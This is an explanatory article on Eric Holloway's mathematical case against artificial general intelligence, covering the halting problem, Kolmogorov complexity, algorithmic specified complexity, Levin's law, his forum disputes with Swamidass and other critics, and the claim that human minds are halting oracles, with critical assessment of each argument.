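# Eric Holloway's information-theoretic case against strong AI and AGI

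## Who Eric Holloway is, the mathematics he uses, and his Baylor research (2016 to 2018)

Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, argues that human minds do things no computer program can do. He concludes from this that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability, is impossible, and that no program will improve itself into a superintelligence.

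His reasons are mathematical and don't depend on the failings of any particular system. Some rest on the halting problem, a limit on what programs can work out about other programs, and others on theorems about information. He has not changed his mind as AI has improved. In *Can AI Create its Own Information?* (2023), Holloway wrote that "the singularity will never happen", meaning the moment when AI takes over from human creativity. In the Mind Matters podcast episode *AI Language Models* (2025), he said that AI models "cannot ever possibly be creative".

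### Career and institutions

Holloway earned his doctorate at Baylor University in Texas, where he published with Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering who works on neural networks. He has also been a captain in the US Air Force and served in Afghanistan. With Jonathan Bartlett he edited *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies* (2017), the proceedings of a conference on alternatives to methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists should explain things by natural causes alone. His profile as EricMH on the discussion forum Peaceful Science lists him as an associate fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. By 2023 he was a senior fellow there.

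The Center opened in Seattle on July 11, 2018, according to *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* by William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading theorist of intelligent design. Marks, who became the Center's director, told AI and Faith that Dembski paid to start it. The Center is part of the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than undirected evolution does. Scientists overwhelmingly regard that view as pseudoscience. Mind Matters, the Center's news site and podcast, carries Holloway's articles for general readers.

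The Center shares more than an address with the intelligent design movement. Its namesake, the engineer Walter Bradley, co-wrote a 1984 book on the origin of life, and the Institute's podcast, Intelligent Design the Future, honours him in *Robert Marks Remembers ID and Tech Pioneer Walter Bradley*. The founding announcement, Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), opens with the question of whether people are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots" produced by unguided evolution. The Center took a position on this question at its founding. Its briefing paper *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018) places the organisation "firmly on the side of humans being exceptional", and the Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* adds that computers "are incapable of nonalgorithmic operations".

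So the Center was committed to the conclusion before the research began. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Holloway also acknowledges what AI has achieved. For Mind Matters, he, Marks and Bartlett ranked ten AI "smash hits" of 2020 and put protein folding first.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints "hello" stops at once, while one that keeps adding one to a counter never does. It is often harder to tell whether a program will stop. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true, and halt if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could tell whether it halts would therefore settle the conjecture.

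The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can do this in every case. *Biological arrow of time* (2024), a paper on complexity in living and computing systems, gives the halting problem as the canonical example of an undecidable problem.

The proof is short. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program p and any input x and always gives the right answer, "halts" or "runs forever". Use H to build a second program, D:

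1. D takes a program p and runs H to find out what p does with its own text as input.
2. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to analyze, and programmers can write software that settles very large families of cases. If a program halts, running it long enough will in principle confirm that. But no program can determine in every case whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. This matters for Holloway's later claim that minds are halting oracles (hypothetical non-algorithmic devices that answer every instance correctly) or something close to them. Solving some hard instances is no evidence for that claim, since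 programs do it too.

### Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic mutual information

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million digits of 010101… have a very small K, because the program only needs to say "print 01 half a million times". A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million, because they have no pattern, so the program has to contain the whole string.

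Most strings are patternless. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed constant. If the program is also given background material C as input, the length of the shortest program that outputs x is K(x|C).

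No program can compute K in general, because of the halting problem. An upper bound is easy to find, since any compressed file gives one. But to be sure that a program is the shortest one for x, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those are still running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop and print x.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare it with Claude Shannon's older theory, in which entropy measures average uncertainty about what a random source will send. Entropy describes the source, while K describes an individual message, so a source with only two possible messages has at most one bit of entropy even if each message is an entire library with an enormous K. Holloway uses both measures,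 and both are in bits, so a reader has to check which one he means.

Algorithmic mutual information, I(x:y), is the number of bits by which knowing y shortens the shortest description of x. Up to small correction terms,

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y).

Let x be 1,000 coin flips. If y is the same sequence backwards, "reverse y" is a short description of x, and I(x:y) is about 1,000. If y copies the first half of x and continues with new flips, I(x:y) is about 500, and if all of y is new, it is about zero. Under Leonid Levin's law of information non-growth, computation and randomness are not expected to increase this quantity. Holloway's dispute with his critics over information concerns that law and algorithmic specified complexity, which combines K(x|C) with the improbability of x.

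### Boxes on scatterplots: the 2016 experiment

If people can do what programs cannot, putting people inside a computing process should help. Holloway discussed both ideas in Mind Matters' *Bingecast* (2019), a half-hour interview that covers topics from the halting problem to paid online crowds and "people in the loop". He and Marks had already tried the second idea in *High Dimensional Human Guided Machine Learning* (2016), which tested whether untrained people could build useful classifiers for data with far too many dimensions to picture.

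They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a scatterplot of about 100 data points along two of the dataset's dimensions and drew rectangles around regions that seemed to belong to one class or the other. A progress bar showed how accurate the rectangles were on about 100 further points, and the website accepted only drawings that scored above 50 per cent. The researchers then measured each drawing's accuracy on a separate set of about 200 points.

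Next, Holloway and Marks turned each drawing into a feature, a column of numbers for a learning algorithm to use. A data point inside the worker's boxes received the drawing's accuracy score, and a point outside them received zero. They trained XGBoost, a library that builds a classifier from many small decision trees, once on these human-made features and once on the raw data, using 2,000 examples each time. They balanced the two classes, so guessing would score about 0.5.

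| Dataset | Human-made features | Test samples | Accuracy, raw data | Accuracy, human features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (synthetic puzzle) | 320 | 600 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Carvana (car auctions) | 194 | 2,230 | 0.521 | 0.481 |
| Homesite (real estate) | 194 | 1,806 | 0.795 | 0.723 |
| Melbourne (grant applications) | 64 | 2,500 | 0.542 | 0.512 |
| Credit (credit risk) | 156 | 18,052 | 0.762 | 0.717 |

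The human features beat the raw data only on Madelon, by half a percentage point, or three test samples out of 600, which is noise. The raw data did better on the other four datasets, by 3 to 7.2 points. On the car auctions, neither version did much better than chance, and the human features did slightly worse than chance. Holloway and Marks acknowledged that the human models "do not outperform standard algorithmic approaches, but are comparable". "Comparable" is generous for Homesite, where the human features gave about 130 more wrong answers.

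They attributed this to lost granularity, since a raw measurement can take many values while a box records little more than inside or outside. This is plausible, and the loss may be worse than they suggest, because their formula as printed leaves out the class the worker assigned to the box. The comparison favoured the human side in one respect, because XGBoost received only the raw dimensions the workers had used (73 of Madelon's 500, for instance). A more informative test would have given XGBoost the raw data and the human features together, to see whether the workers had noticed anything the algorithm missed.

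A test of this kind can show whether people looking at two dimensions at a time produce helpful features at a reasonable price, but not whether minds can do more than programs. The boxes a worker draws are themselves a short program, so a human victory would have shown only that people are good at finding programs. Likewise, the defeat does not refute Holloway's thesis, which concerns what no program could do even in principle.

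### A theorem about detecting novelty

Researchers on open-ended evolution try to build simulations that never stop producing new and surprising organisms, but the simulations tend to reach a "novelty plateau", after which nothing new appears. In 2018 Holloway and Marks published a conference paper with a proof that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty.

The proof relies on Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a program can establish about complexity. Suppose a program V, 10,000 bits long, prints only true statements of the form "K(x) is greater than n". A slightly larger program, perhaps 11,000 bits long, could run V until it names some x with K(x) greater than one million, and then print x. But then K(x) would be at most 11,000, so V's statement would be false. V can therefore never print that K(x) is greater than one million for any string x, although this is true of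 nearly every string longer than a million bits or so.

The argument about novelty is roughly that if every new product contains something the earlier ones do not supply, the complexity of the whole collection grows without bound. A detector that confirmed this would have to certify larger and larger values of K, but by Chaitin's theorem it cannot certify values far above its own length. Holloway and Marks concluded that the observation of unbounded novelty in evolutionary programs is nonalgorithmic and, in that sense, unknowable.

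This result concerns detecting novelty. Whether a program can produce novelty is a separate question, and the answer depends on how novelty is measured. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) point out that a trivial program can reach states whose Kolmogorov complexity grows without limit just by printing every string in order (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on), though nobody would call such a list inventive. The program is short, but specifying one of its outputs also requires that output's position in the list, which accounts for the extra bits.

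They therefore turned to stricter measures that give random strings a low score, and required complexity to grow without significant drops. These results fit Holloway's case better. Such complex states can exist, but no algorithm can find the whole sequence of them, and their only example of a system with this stronger growth needs a solution to the halting problem to run. They proved that such growth in a computable system requires undecidability about when the adapted states arrive, but not that a computable system can never reach those states.

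### The king's invention machine

In August 2018 Holloway turned the theorem into a fable, *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?*, published in Mind Matters. An inventor offers to sell a king the Innovator for one quintillion bitcoin. The machine combines rules with randomness and invents forever. The king's adviser objects that every invention has a shortest possible recipe, and so does the Innovator. If the Innovator's recipe is 100 lines long, and each of its first 1,000 inventions contains a step found in none of the others, the combined recipe for all of them must run to at least 1,000 lines. But the Innovator's 100 lines produce all 1,000 inventions, which is a contradiction, so the inventor withdraws his offer.

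The adviser's claim is about what a machine can produce, and it is right for a machine without randomness. The first 1,000 outputs of a fixed program can be described by the program itself plus "stop after 1,000". (The program that prints every string is an exception only because the measure there applies to single strings, while the adviser's applies to the whole list.) But this is a very demanding standard of novelty. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so by the adviser's standard a mathematician who proves a deep theorem has added almost nothing to the axioms. Few people would accept that as a definition of originality, and there is no agreed alternative. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) finds unresolved ambiguities in how researchers define and measure creativity and open-endedness.

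However, the Innovator uses randomness, which removes the contradiction. Coin flips add bits, so the 100 lines alone no longer determine which 1,000 inventions appear. Reproducing those inventions requires both the lines and the record of the flips. The adviser's better point is that most random combinations are junk, and that a fixed rule for picking out the good ones will be too narrow. But a selector doesn't have to prove anything about Kolmogorov complexity. It can test whether a device works or beats the last one, and a fixed test of that kind can keep passing new designs indefinitely.

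In his commentary under the fable, Holloway goes well beyond the theorem. He told Mind Matters that the limit in the 2018 paper holds for both AI and unguided evolution. In plain language, he said, computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate". He argued that people do originate, since they write the programs, and so "my proof shows that the human mind cannot be a computer program". The adviser in the fable is more careful, telling the king only that the limit would not apply to human beings *if* they are not machines.

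Holloway's conclusion follows from the theorem only if human inventiveness is unlimited in the sense the proof requires. No record of human achievement can establish that, because people have so far produced a finite number of inventions, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it.

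## The dispute over whether computation can create information (2018 to 2020)

In August 2018, Holloway argued on Peaceful Science, the online forum of the computational biologist Joshua Swamidass, that no mixture of chance and computation can create information. The information in living things must therefore have some other source, he argued. He added that humans can create information but machines cannot. His argument combines a proposed measure of design with one of Levin's theorems.

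### A score for design

Dembski proposed in 1998 that an event points to design if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern that someone could have given independently of the event. Critics complained that nobody could measure "fits a pattern". Ewert, Dembski and Marks, in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, answered them with a formula:

ASC(x, C, p) = −log₂ p(x) − K(x|C).

The first term is the improbability of the string x, in bits, if a chance process p produced it. The second is the length of x's shortest description given the background material C. A run of coin flips scores about zero or a little below, because describing it takes about as many bits as its improbability. A string scores high only if p would hardly ever produce it and C makes it easy to describe.

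Chance rarely produces a high score. If x has an ASC of at least m, the formula can be rearranged to give

p(x) ≤ 2^(−m) × 2^(−K(x|C)).

The next step is to sum both sides over every x that has an ASC of at least m bits. The left side becomes the probability that the process produces such a string. On the right, the terms 2^(−K(x|C)) add up to at most 1, as long as no program is the start of a longer one, which is a standard convention in this field. So p yields an ASC of at least m bits with probability at most 2^(−m), which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

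The result depends on choosing the right p, though. Suppose the shortest description of a string of 100 zeros is 10 bits long. Fair coin flips produce the string with probability 2^(−100), so its ASC is 100 − 10 = 90 bits, and coin flips are not a plausible source. But under a process that prints 100 zeros half the time, such as a sensor that often gets stuck, the improbability is only 1 bit and the ASC is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

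A high score is therefore evidence against p, but it is evidence for design only when no other natural process can explain the result. Ewert and colleagues give the example of 1,000 flips of a coin that favours one side by two to one. They score the sequence at about 343 bits if p is a fair coin and about −20 if p is the true, biased one. They calculated the coin's entropy with natural logarithms. In bits, the first score should be about 62, which is still more than enough to reject a fair coin. Nobody designed the sequence, and they acknowledge that a high score "does not exclude the existence of another more accurate model".

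### Levin's law and Holloway's inference

The theorem is Levin's law of information non-growth. For any computable function f and any strings x and y,

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c,

where the allowance c depends on f but not on x or y. It covers the information in the program itself, since a program that contains the text of *Hamlet* can print *Hamlet* from a blank input. Randomness gets an allowance too, because lucky coin flips can match anything, but the probability of gaining m bits that way is at most about 2^(−m). Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), remarks that torturing an uninformed witness reveals nothing about the crime.

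The mathematics is sound. Grünwald and Vitányi prove the version for individual strings. Vereshchagin's *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) supplies a missing proof of the probabilistic version for infinite sequences, which Levin stated in 1974.

Holloway, in the thread *Eric Holloway: Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (2018), connected the score to the law. Let p(x) be 2^(−K(x)), so that simple strings are likely and complex ones rare. The first term of ASC is then just K(x), and if C* is the shortest program for C,

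ASC = K(x) − K(x|C*) = I(x:C).

With this choice of p, ASC is algorithmic mutual information, and Levin's law applies to it. Holloway then reasoned as follows:

1. Determinism and randomness provably cannot generate mutual information.
2. All natural processes consist of determinism and randomness.
3. So natural processes cannot produce mutual information.
4. Mutual information exists.
5. So something beyond determinism and randomness must exist.

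From there, he wrote, it is "a short step" to the immaterial soul and the existence of God.

Step 1 claims more than Levin proved. If someone flips a coin 1,000 times, writes down the results and photocopies the page, the two pages share about 1,000 bits of mutual information, produced only by chance and copying. Levin's law allows this because it limits the information a process can gain about a target y that was already fixed, and neither page contains information about such a target. Holloway's argument reaches step 5 only if the information in living things is about a target that natural processes had no access to.

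### The exchanges with Swamidass

Swamidass asked Holloway to define his terms and test the claim in a simulation. Holloway's derivation was that a program E working on data X can have no more information about Y than the two bring with them:

I(E,X:Y) ≤ I(X:Y) + I(E:Y).

If neither the program nor the data carries information about Y, the output can't either. If the program does carry some, he argued, something must have put it there, and that source still has to be explained.

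As written, this inequality is false. Suppose X and E are two separate lists of 1,000 coin flips, and Y records whether the two flips at each position agree. Neither list alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it. The inequality holds if the program is independent of X and Y jointly, so the argument can be repaired, but only with that stronger assumption.

Nobody can compute K, so Holloway's simulation estimated it with a compression program. In *The EricMH Information Argument and Simulation*, Swamidass (2018) reran the code 1,000 times. The prediction that processing X would not increase its information about Y held in 512 runs, and in 700 runs of a control in which Y was the same as X. Swamidass considered the equation falsified, which goes too far, because he also noted that the deviations were about equally large in both directions, as errors in the estimates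 would produce. But he did show that a theorem about the exact quantity guarantees very little about the estimates people can calculate.

Holloway partly agreed. He maintained that evolution cannot increase exact algorithmic mutual information, but allowed that it might increase the approximate kind, and that this might be the only kind that matters. A second simulation hurt his case more, because Swamidass found that its compressor assigned every 1,000-bit string a length of 1,001 bits, and so measured no shared information even between a string and itself. After he replaced it with gzip, a common compressor, the main prediction held in 60 per cent of runs.

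In September they turned to ASC. Swamidass had coded it in a few lines of Python, using letter frequencies to estimate p and gzip to estimate K, and a test passage scored 817 bits. He asked Holloway whether such a score could be too high. Marks's group had argued that it couldn't, because a compressor can overestimate K but never underestimate it, so the calculated ASC is a lower bound.

That addresses the problem with K but not the one with p. Swamidass gave three reasons biologists cannot get p right: some natural causes are still undiscovered, nobody knows exactly how the known ones interact, and much of the relevant information lies outside the DNA sequence. He expected all three to push ASC up, so a high score in biology would mostly reflect what biologists don't know.

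In his closing post, Holloway argued that nobody needs the exact p. He pointed out that if strings come from the estimated distribution, their estimated improbability is on average no greater than their true improbability. That is correct, but real data come from the true process, so a wrong p makes them look *more* improbable on average. For example, treating the biased coin as fair adds about 82 bits over 1,000 flips. Holloway also suggested subtracting a margin for possible overestimation. This would work if the size of the margin were known, but nobody can determine it when unknown causes are involved.

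Neither man changed his position much. Swamidass accepted the abstract theorem but denied that it had any practical importance for biology. Holloway granted that his experiment could have been more rigorous but said that his apology in August had not been a concession. He also objected that no experiment can disprove a proof, which is true, although an experiment can show that a proof doesn't apply to the case at hand.

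In October, Swamidass argued in *The Law of Information Non Growth* (2018) that the law covers a whole system, while biologists measure information in DNA, which is a small part of one. A participant in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway* (2018) wrote that the whole system includes the organism, the ecosystem, the planet and the sun, so a ban on growth in its total information does not determine whether two copies of a genome can come to share more.

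Swamidass's example was cancer, a natural process that adds new functional information (the kind that makes a sequence do something) to a tumour's genome. Holloway replied that functional information is a lower bound on mutual information (MI), so any amount of it indicates design. Yet in the same thread he said he had found "a way that one can get MI through randomness and determinism". He said that it required fair coin flips and didn't support Swamidass's cancer example, but the claim is still hard to reconcile with step 1.

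### English, Felsenstein and the conservation proof

David Nemati and Holloway later published a paper in BIO-Complexity, the Discovery Institute's house journal, with a proof that algorithmic specified complexity (ASC) is conserved. Tom English, a longtime critic of intelligent design mathematics, responded on the blog The Skeptical Zone. According to *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* (Felsenstein, 2019), English gave simple counterexamples and identified errors in the proof.

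The example of 100 zeros shows how conservation can fail. If a function turns every 100-bit string into 100 zeros and its input is a string of coin flips, the input scores about zero. If p is still the fair-coin distribution, the output scores 90 bits, and a one-line program has created all of them. If p instead describes what the function does, the zeros are certain and the score is −10. The limit on ASC holds only when p accounts for every process that has acted on the string, which Swamidass had said biologists cannot do.

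Joe Felsenstein, a population geneticist, thought the conservation question was irrelevant. Natural selection favours fitness, and Felsenstein knew of no correlation between how fit an organism is and how briefly it can be described. ASC rises as descriptions get shorter, so a limit on ASC would seem to limit how *simple* organisms can become. Holloway also had not made clear whether the string x stands for the genome or the body.

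Felsenstein also objected that the theorems apply a function to a single genotype, whereas selection chooses among the members of a varied population. A defender of ASC could avoid this objection by letting x describe the whole population, but the question about fitness is harder to answer. Felsenstein recalled in *Eric Holloway Needs Help Again* (2019) that he had asked how the argument refutes simple calculations in which fit genotypes spread, and wrote that Holloway "never engaged with these issues".

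Holloway gave a general answer to his critics in a guest post, *An Artificial Controversy*. He wrote that he had pressed Felsenstein, English, Swamidass and Jeffrey Shallit, another critic of Dembski, without finding a precise reason why they thought Dembski was wrong. He described Dembski's "complex specified information" as mutual information with the added condition that the specification is independent of the event. With that condition, he argued, its conservation agrees with Levin's law and with the data processing inequality, the corresponding theorem for Shannon information. This states the case better than the five steps because it includes the condition that step 1 leaves out, but it also requires someone to show that living things meet that condition.

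### Whether selection can consult its target

Suppose y is a secret string of 100 random bits. By Levin's law, a program with no access to y should not be expected to gain information about y, however many guesses it prints.

Now suppose the program may flip one bit of its guess at a time and be told whether the new string matches y in more places. It keeps the flips that help and undoes the others. After trying at most 100 flips, its string is identical to y, and their mutual information has risen from about zero to about 100 bits. This doesn't break Levin's law, because each answer depended on y and gave the program up to one bit of information about it.

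Natural selection resembles the second program. The environment affects which variants leave more offspring, so information about the environment passes into the genome. Holloway told Swamidass that information in DNA means a correlation between the DNA and its environment. If so, the environment is the target, and selection is in contact with it in every generation.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes measuring how much an organism's form reveals about where it lives, and vice versa. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) cites evidence that such information increases, drawn from computer simulations and experiments with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete. This information can also fall abruptly when the environment changes. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (2022) treats the environment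 as the sender of a message and the population as its receiver, and finds that a Bayesian method can identify the superior genotype much faster than evolution does.

Much of this work uses Shannon's version of mutual information, but the argument fails here too, because the data processing inequality applies only to processing that has no further access to the source.

An environment needs no outside source of information about itself, just as the secret string y needed none. This also answers the objection Holloway could repeat, that the problem has moved back a level and the environment must have got its information from somewhere. It is still reasonable to ask why the world contains environments in which small improvements lead to further ones, and Levin's law doesn't answer that question.

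Learning programs get around the law in the same way, by taking in information from outside. A robot that learns to walk by falling over gets information from its contact with the floor, and a program that receives corrections on labelled photographs gets it from whoever labelled them. Without feedback, neither would be expected to learn anything new about the outside world, but the same is true of a person in a sealed room. In the August exchange, Swamidass had similarly argued that nothing in information theory exempts intelligence from its limits. Holloway answered that intelligence is a halting oracle, which can calculate K and so is not bound by Levin's law. As another participant told him, his claims ultimately depend on humans being halting oracles.

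## The claim that human minds are halting oracles (2018 to 2021)

To explain why Levin's law does not limit people, Holloway at first defined intelligence as whatever can create information from scratch, in the Peaceful Science thread *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* (2018). Under Levin's law, programs cannot do this, so he concluded that intelligence is a halting oracle. Swamidass asked what evidence there was that humans have any intelligence in that sense. Holloway offered some in a series of Mind Matters articles between November 2018 and 2021.

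### Bartlett's proposal and the partial oracle

The hypothesis came from Jonathan Bartlett, who had proposed in a 2014 paper that the human mind be modelled as a halting oracle. In *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (2019), he argued that computers derive theorems from axioms, the starting truths of a system, but never supply the axioms. A programmer can tell a program which traits mark code that halts, but each of those traits is an axiom that a person had to discover. Bartlett acknowledged that people may have a fixed stock of axioms that they are slowly working through, in which case computers could catch up, but he thought the history of mathematics was evidence against this.

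A program can easily supply axioms, though, by printing every possible statement in turn. Picking the true ones is hard, and people get that wrong too. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on an axiom that looked obvious until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it led to a contradiction. Mathematicians propose axioms, work out the consequences and drop the ones that fail. Turing's proof does not rule out a program that does the same.

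Holloway's *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018) began with the obvious objection that anyone can write a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture, but nobody can say whether it will halt. He answered that people might be *partial* halting oracles. Even if one entry is removed from the complete list of halting questions and their answers, no program can answer all the rest, because a programmer could add the missing answer to it in one line and solve the halting problem. Holloway added that infinitely many entries can be removed and still leave a set that no program can fully answer.

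That depends on which entries you remove. If you keep only the programs that contain no loops (or anything that acts like one), infinitely many questions remain, and a program that always prints "halts" answers them all correctly. So a mind could answer infinitely many halting questions and still do nothing that a program can't. The partial oracle is a coherent idea, and it answers the objection about unsolved conjectures, but Holloway still has to show that no program could cover the questions people can settle. Without that condition, the term excludes very little. In the thread *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, one participant offered his dog as an example, because it had worked out that a ball thrown uphill will stop.

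Holloway also argued that an oracle would have observable effects. In his example, someone who wants a new piece of software, "Facegramizon", describes it to a computer, which runs every possible program until one fits the description. A program that never halts would stall the search unless the computer ran a little of each program in turn, which is very slow. An oracle could rule out the non-halting programs in advance. Holloway concluded that when a search goes much faster than it should, an oracle may be the best explanation.

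A complete oracle could do far better than that. You could ask it whether a search through all the programs that begin with 0 would ever find a fit, use the answer to fix the first bit, and then ask about the next. Finding a program of 1,000 bits would take roughly 1,000 questions. People don't develop software this way, but go through months of drafts and bug reports. A partial oracle might be much weaker, but then its effects would be harder to distinguish from those of an ordinary rule of thumb, which also speeds up a search by skipping unpromising candidates.

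### Whether an oracle is logically possible

Swamidass thought the idea self-contradictory. He restated Turing's proof, in which a program g gives its own code to the supposed oracle and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, and argued that it rules out all halting oracles. He then used this conclusion against intelligent design, arguing that if only an oracle can create the information that supposedly marks design, and oracles are impossible, then either something else creates that information or it doesn't exist.

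Holloway replied that the proof covers only Turing machines, the idealised computers that Turing used to define what a program can do. To rule out every oracle, Swamidass would also need what Holloway called the "Total Turing Premise", that Turing machines can carry out every possible process. Holloway wrote that he would "concede ID is false" if someone had proved that premise.

Holloway was right about the logic. The contradiction arises only if g can call the oracle as a subroutine, and an ordinary program can't. Turing introduced oracles in 1939, and computability theorists have reasoned about them ever since. A machine with a halting oracle for ordinary programs can decide whether each of those programs halts. It can't do this for every machine that has the same oracle, because one of them can be built like g. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation with machines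 that can call it, and so on without end.

Holloway used this hierarchy in *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (2021), a dialogue with a sceptic who proposes a program that does the opposite of whatever Holloway predicts. He would fail on that program, but so would a machine with access to an infinite table of every ordinary program's halting status. His failure therefore doesn't show that he lacks such access. Swamidass also softened his position. In *Is God a Halting Oracle?* he allowed that God might be one, which would make no sense if halting oracles were self-contradictory.

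Whether nature contains an oracle is a separate question. The forum participant BruceS pointed to solutions of Einstein's equations in which an observer could, in principle, learn the result of an infinitely long computation, though nobody knows whether our universe has such regions. Swamidass sided with the logician Martin Davis, who objected that machines of this kind produce uncomputable outputs only because someone has assumed uncomputable inputs. According to Copeland's *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Turing didn't assert the Total Turing Premise.

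The premise is therefore unproven, as Holloway said, but that doesn't support the idea that *people* are oracles. He said he thought the premise was false because mutual information exists, but a photocopier can produce mutual information. In the 2021 dialogue he made his larger conclusion conditional, arguing that if people could be shown to beat every algorithm, they would have to be in contact with "an infinite, non-physical realm", since no infinite table fits in the physical world.

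### Programmers and their loops

His main evidence that people beat every algorithm comes from programming. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019), he argued that good programmers reliably choose programs that halt, and that nobody had fully automated their work. He found both facts easy to explain if the mind is a halting oracle and hard to explain if it is a program.

But programmers write their own programs rather than having to judge arbitrary ones, and they favour code whose halting is easy to see. A payroll program works through a list of employees and stops at the end. In a harder case, the programmer looks for a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero. Software can check this kind of reasoning. It can also write millions of halting programs if it uses a language in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions. Most of those programs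 would be useless, but that means useful code is scarce, not that halting code is. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge noted in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.

Programmers also make mistakes, as Swamidass pointed out, and accidental endless loops are common. Holloway recalled that as a student he expected to be able to tell whether any program would halt by watching it closely enough, but later accepted that he couldn't. He then took the weaker view that people are better at this than algorithms, because programmers write complex programs that halt even though very simple ones are hard to prove to halt. This argument holds algorithms to a standard of proof that programmers usually don't meet when they are confident a loop will end. Turing's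 theorem concerns programs that are never wrong, and it doesn't show that a program allowed as many errors as a person must do worse.

Holloway cites the failure to automate programming as evidence, but that failure reflected the software of 2019, and the evidence is much weaker now. He also argues that people invent things Levin's law would forbid a program to invent, which overlooks what inventors learn from the world as they work.

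### What observation could reveal an oracle

In the February 2019 article, Holloway also wrote that, as far as anyone knows, the physical world is finite and discrete, so a finite string of symbols can describe everything a person ever does. Some program can print that string. He called such a program a "regurgence" and conceded that it must be possible, at least in theory.

Holloway argued that an intelligent program should be shorter than its output, so he didn't count a program that merely stores its output as intelligent, any more than a video recording is. But not every string has a shorter description, and he called the continued assumption that a suitable short program exists belief in an "algorithm of the gaps". He wanted to rule out such a program by direct proof, as one can prove, without trying every number, that no positive whole number solves 3 + x = 1.

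The proof needs a premise about people that has to come from observation. Holloway claimed that enough tests could make it arbitrarily improbable that the mind is an algorithm. But any test has a finite number of questions, so a program that contains all the answers would pass it. Holloway's defence was that such a program might be too large to fit in the universe.

That defence is weaker than it looks for halting questions. If you know exactly how many programs of up to 1,000 bits eventually halt, you can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and then you know that the rest never will. The count takes at most 1,001 bits, which would fit in a text message, and with it one short program can correctly answer more than 10³⁰⁰ halting questions. Holloway came close to this point in *Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?* (2019). He imagined an AI with unlimited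 memory and the power to freeze the world while it thinks. He argued that the world would stay frozen because the AI can't tell in advance how many of the programs will stop, so it never knows when to stop waiting. He was right that the AI couldn't, in general, work out the number itself, but no finite set of answers can show that it wasn't given the number.

Such a program would be unimaginably slow, so if someone quickly and correctly answered hard halting questions picked at random, that could count as evidence for Holloway's inference. But the answers would be hard to check. An examiner can confirm "halts" by running the program in question, given enough time. To confirm "runs forever", the examiner needs a proof, and if one follows from accepted axioms, a program that lists every proof from those axioms will eventually find it too. If there is no such proof, the examiner doesn't know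 the right answer. Holloway's articles report no such test.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives both versions. Both start from Kurt Gödel's theorem about formal systems, fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system with a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would prove something false. So if the system is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

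Lucas argued that a machine for proving theorems is a formal system and so can't prove its own Gödel sentence, G. A person can see that G is true, so the person is not that machine. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new machine has a new Gödel sentence.

The standard reply, which Lucas heard from the philosopher Hilary Putnam before he published, is that people see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, which the machine can also prove. To assert G outright, you have to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If human minds are such systems, we can't verify our own consistency either. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policies, since people drop a contradiction when they notice it. That describes well what people try to do,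 but it doesn't establish that they succeed. Raatikainen, a philosopher of logic, counts himself among the many logicians, beginning with Gödel and Turing, who have found such arguments flawed.

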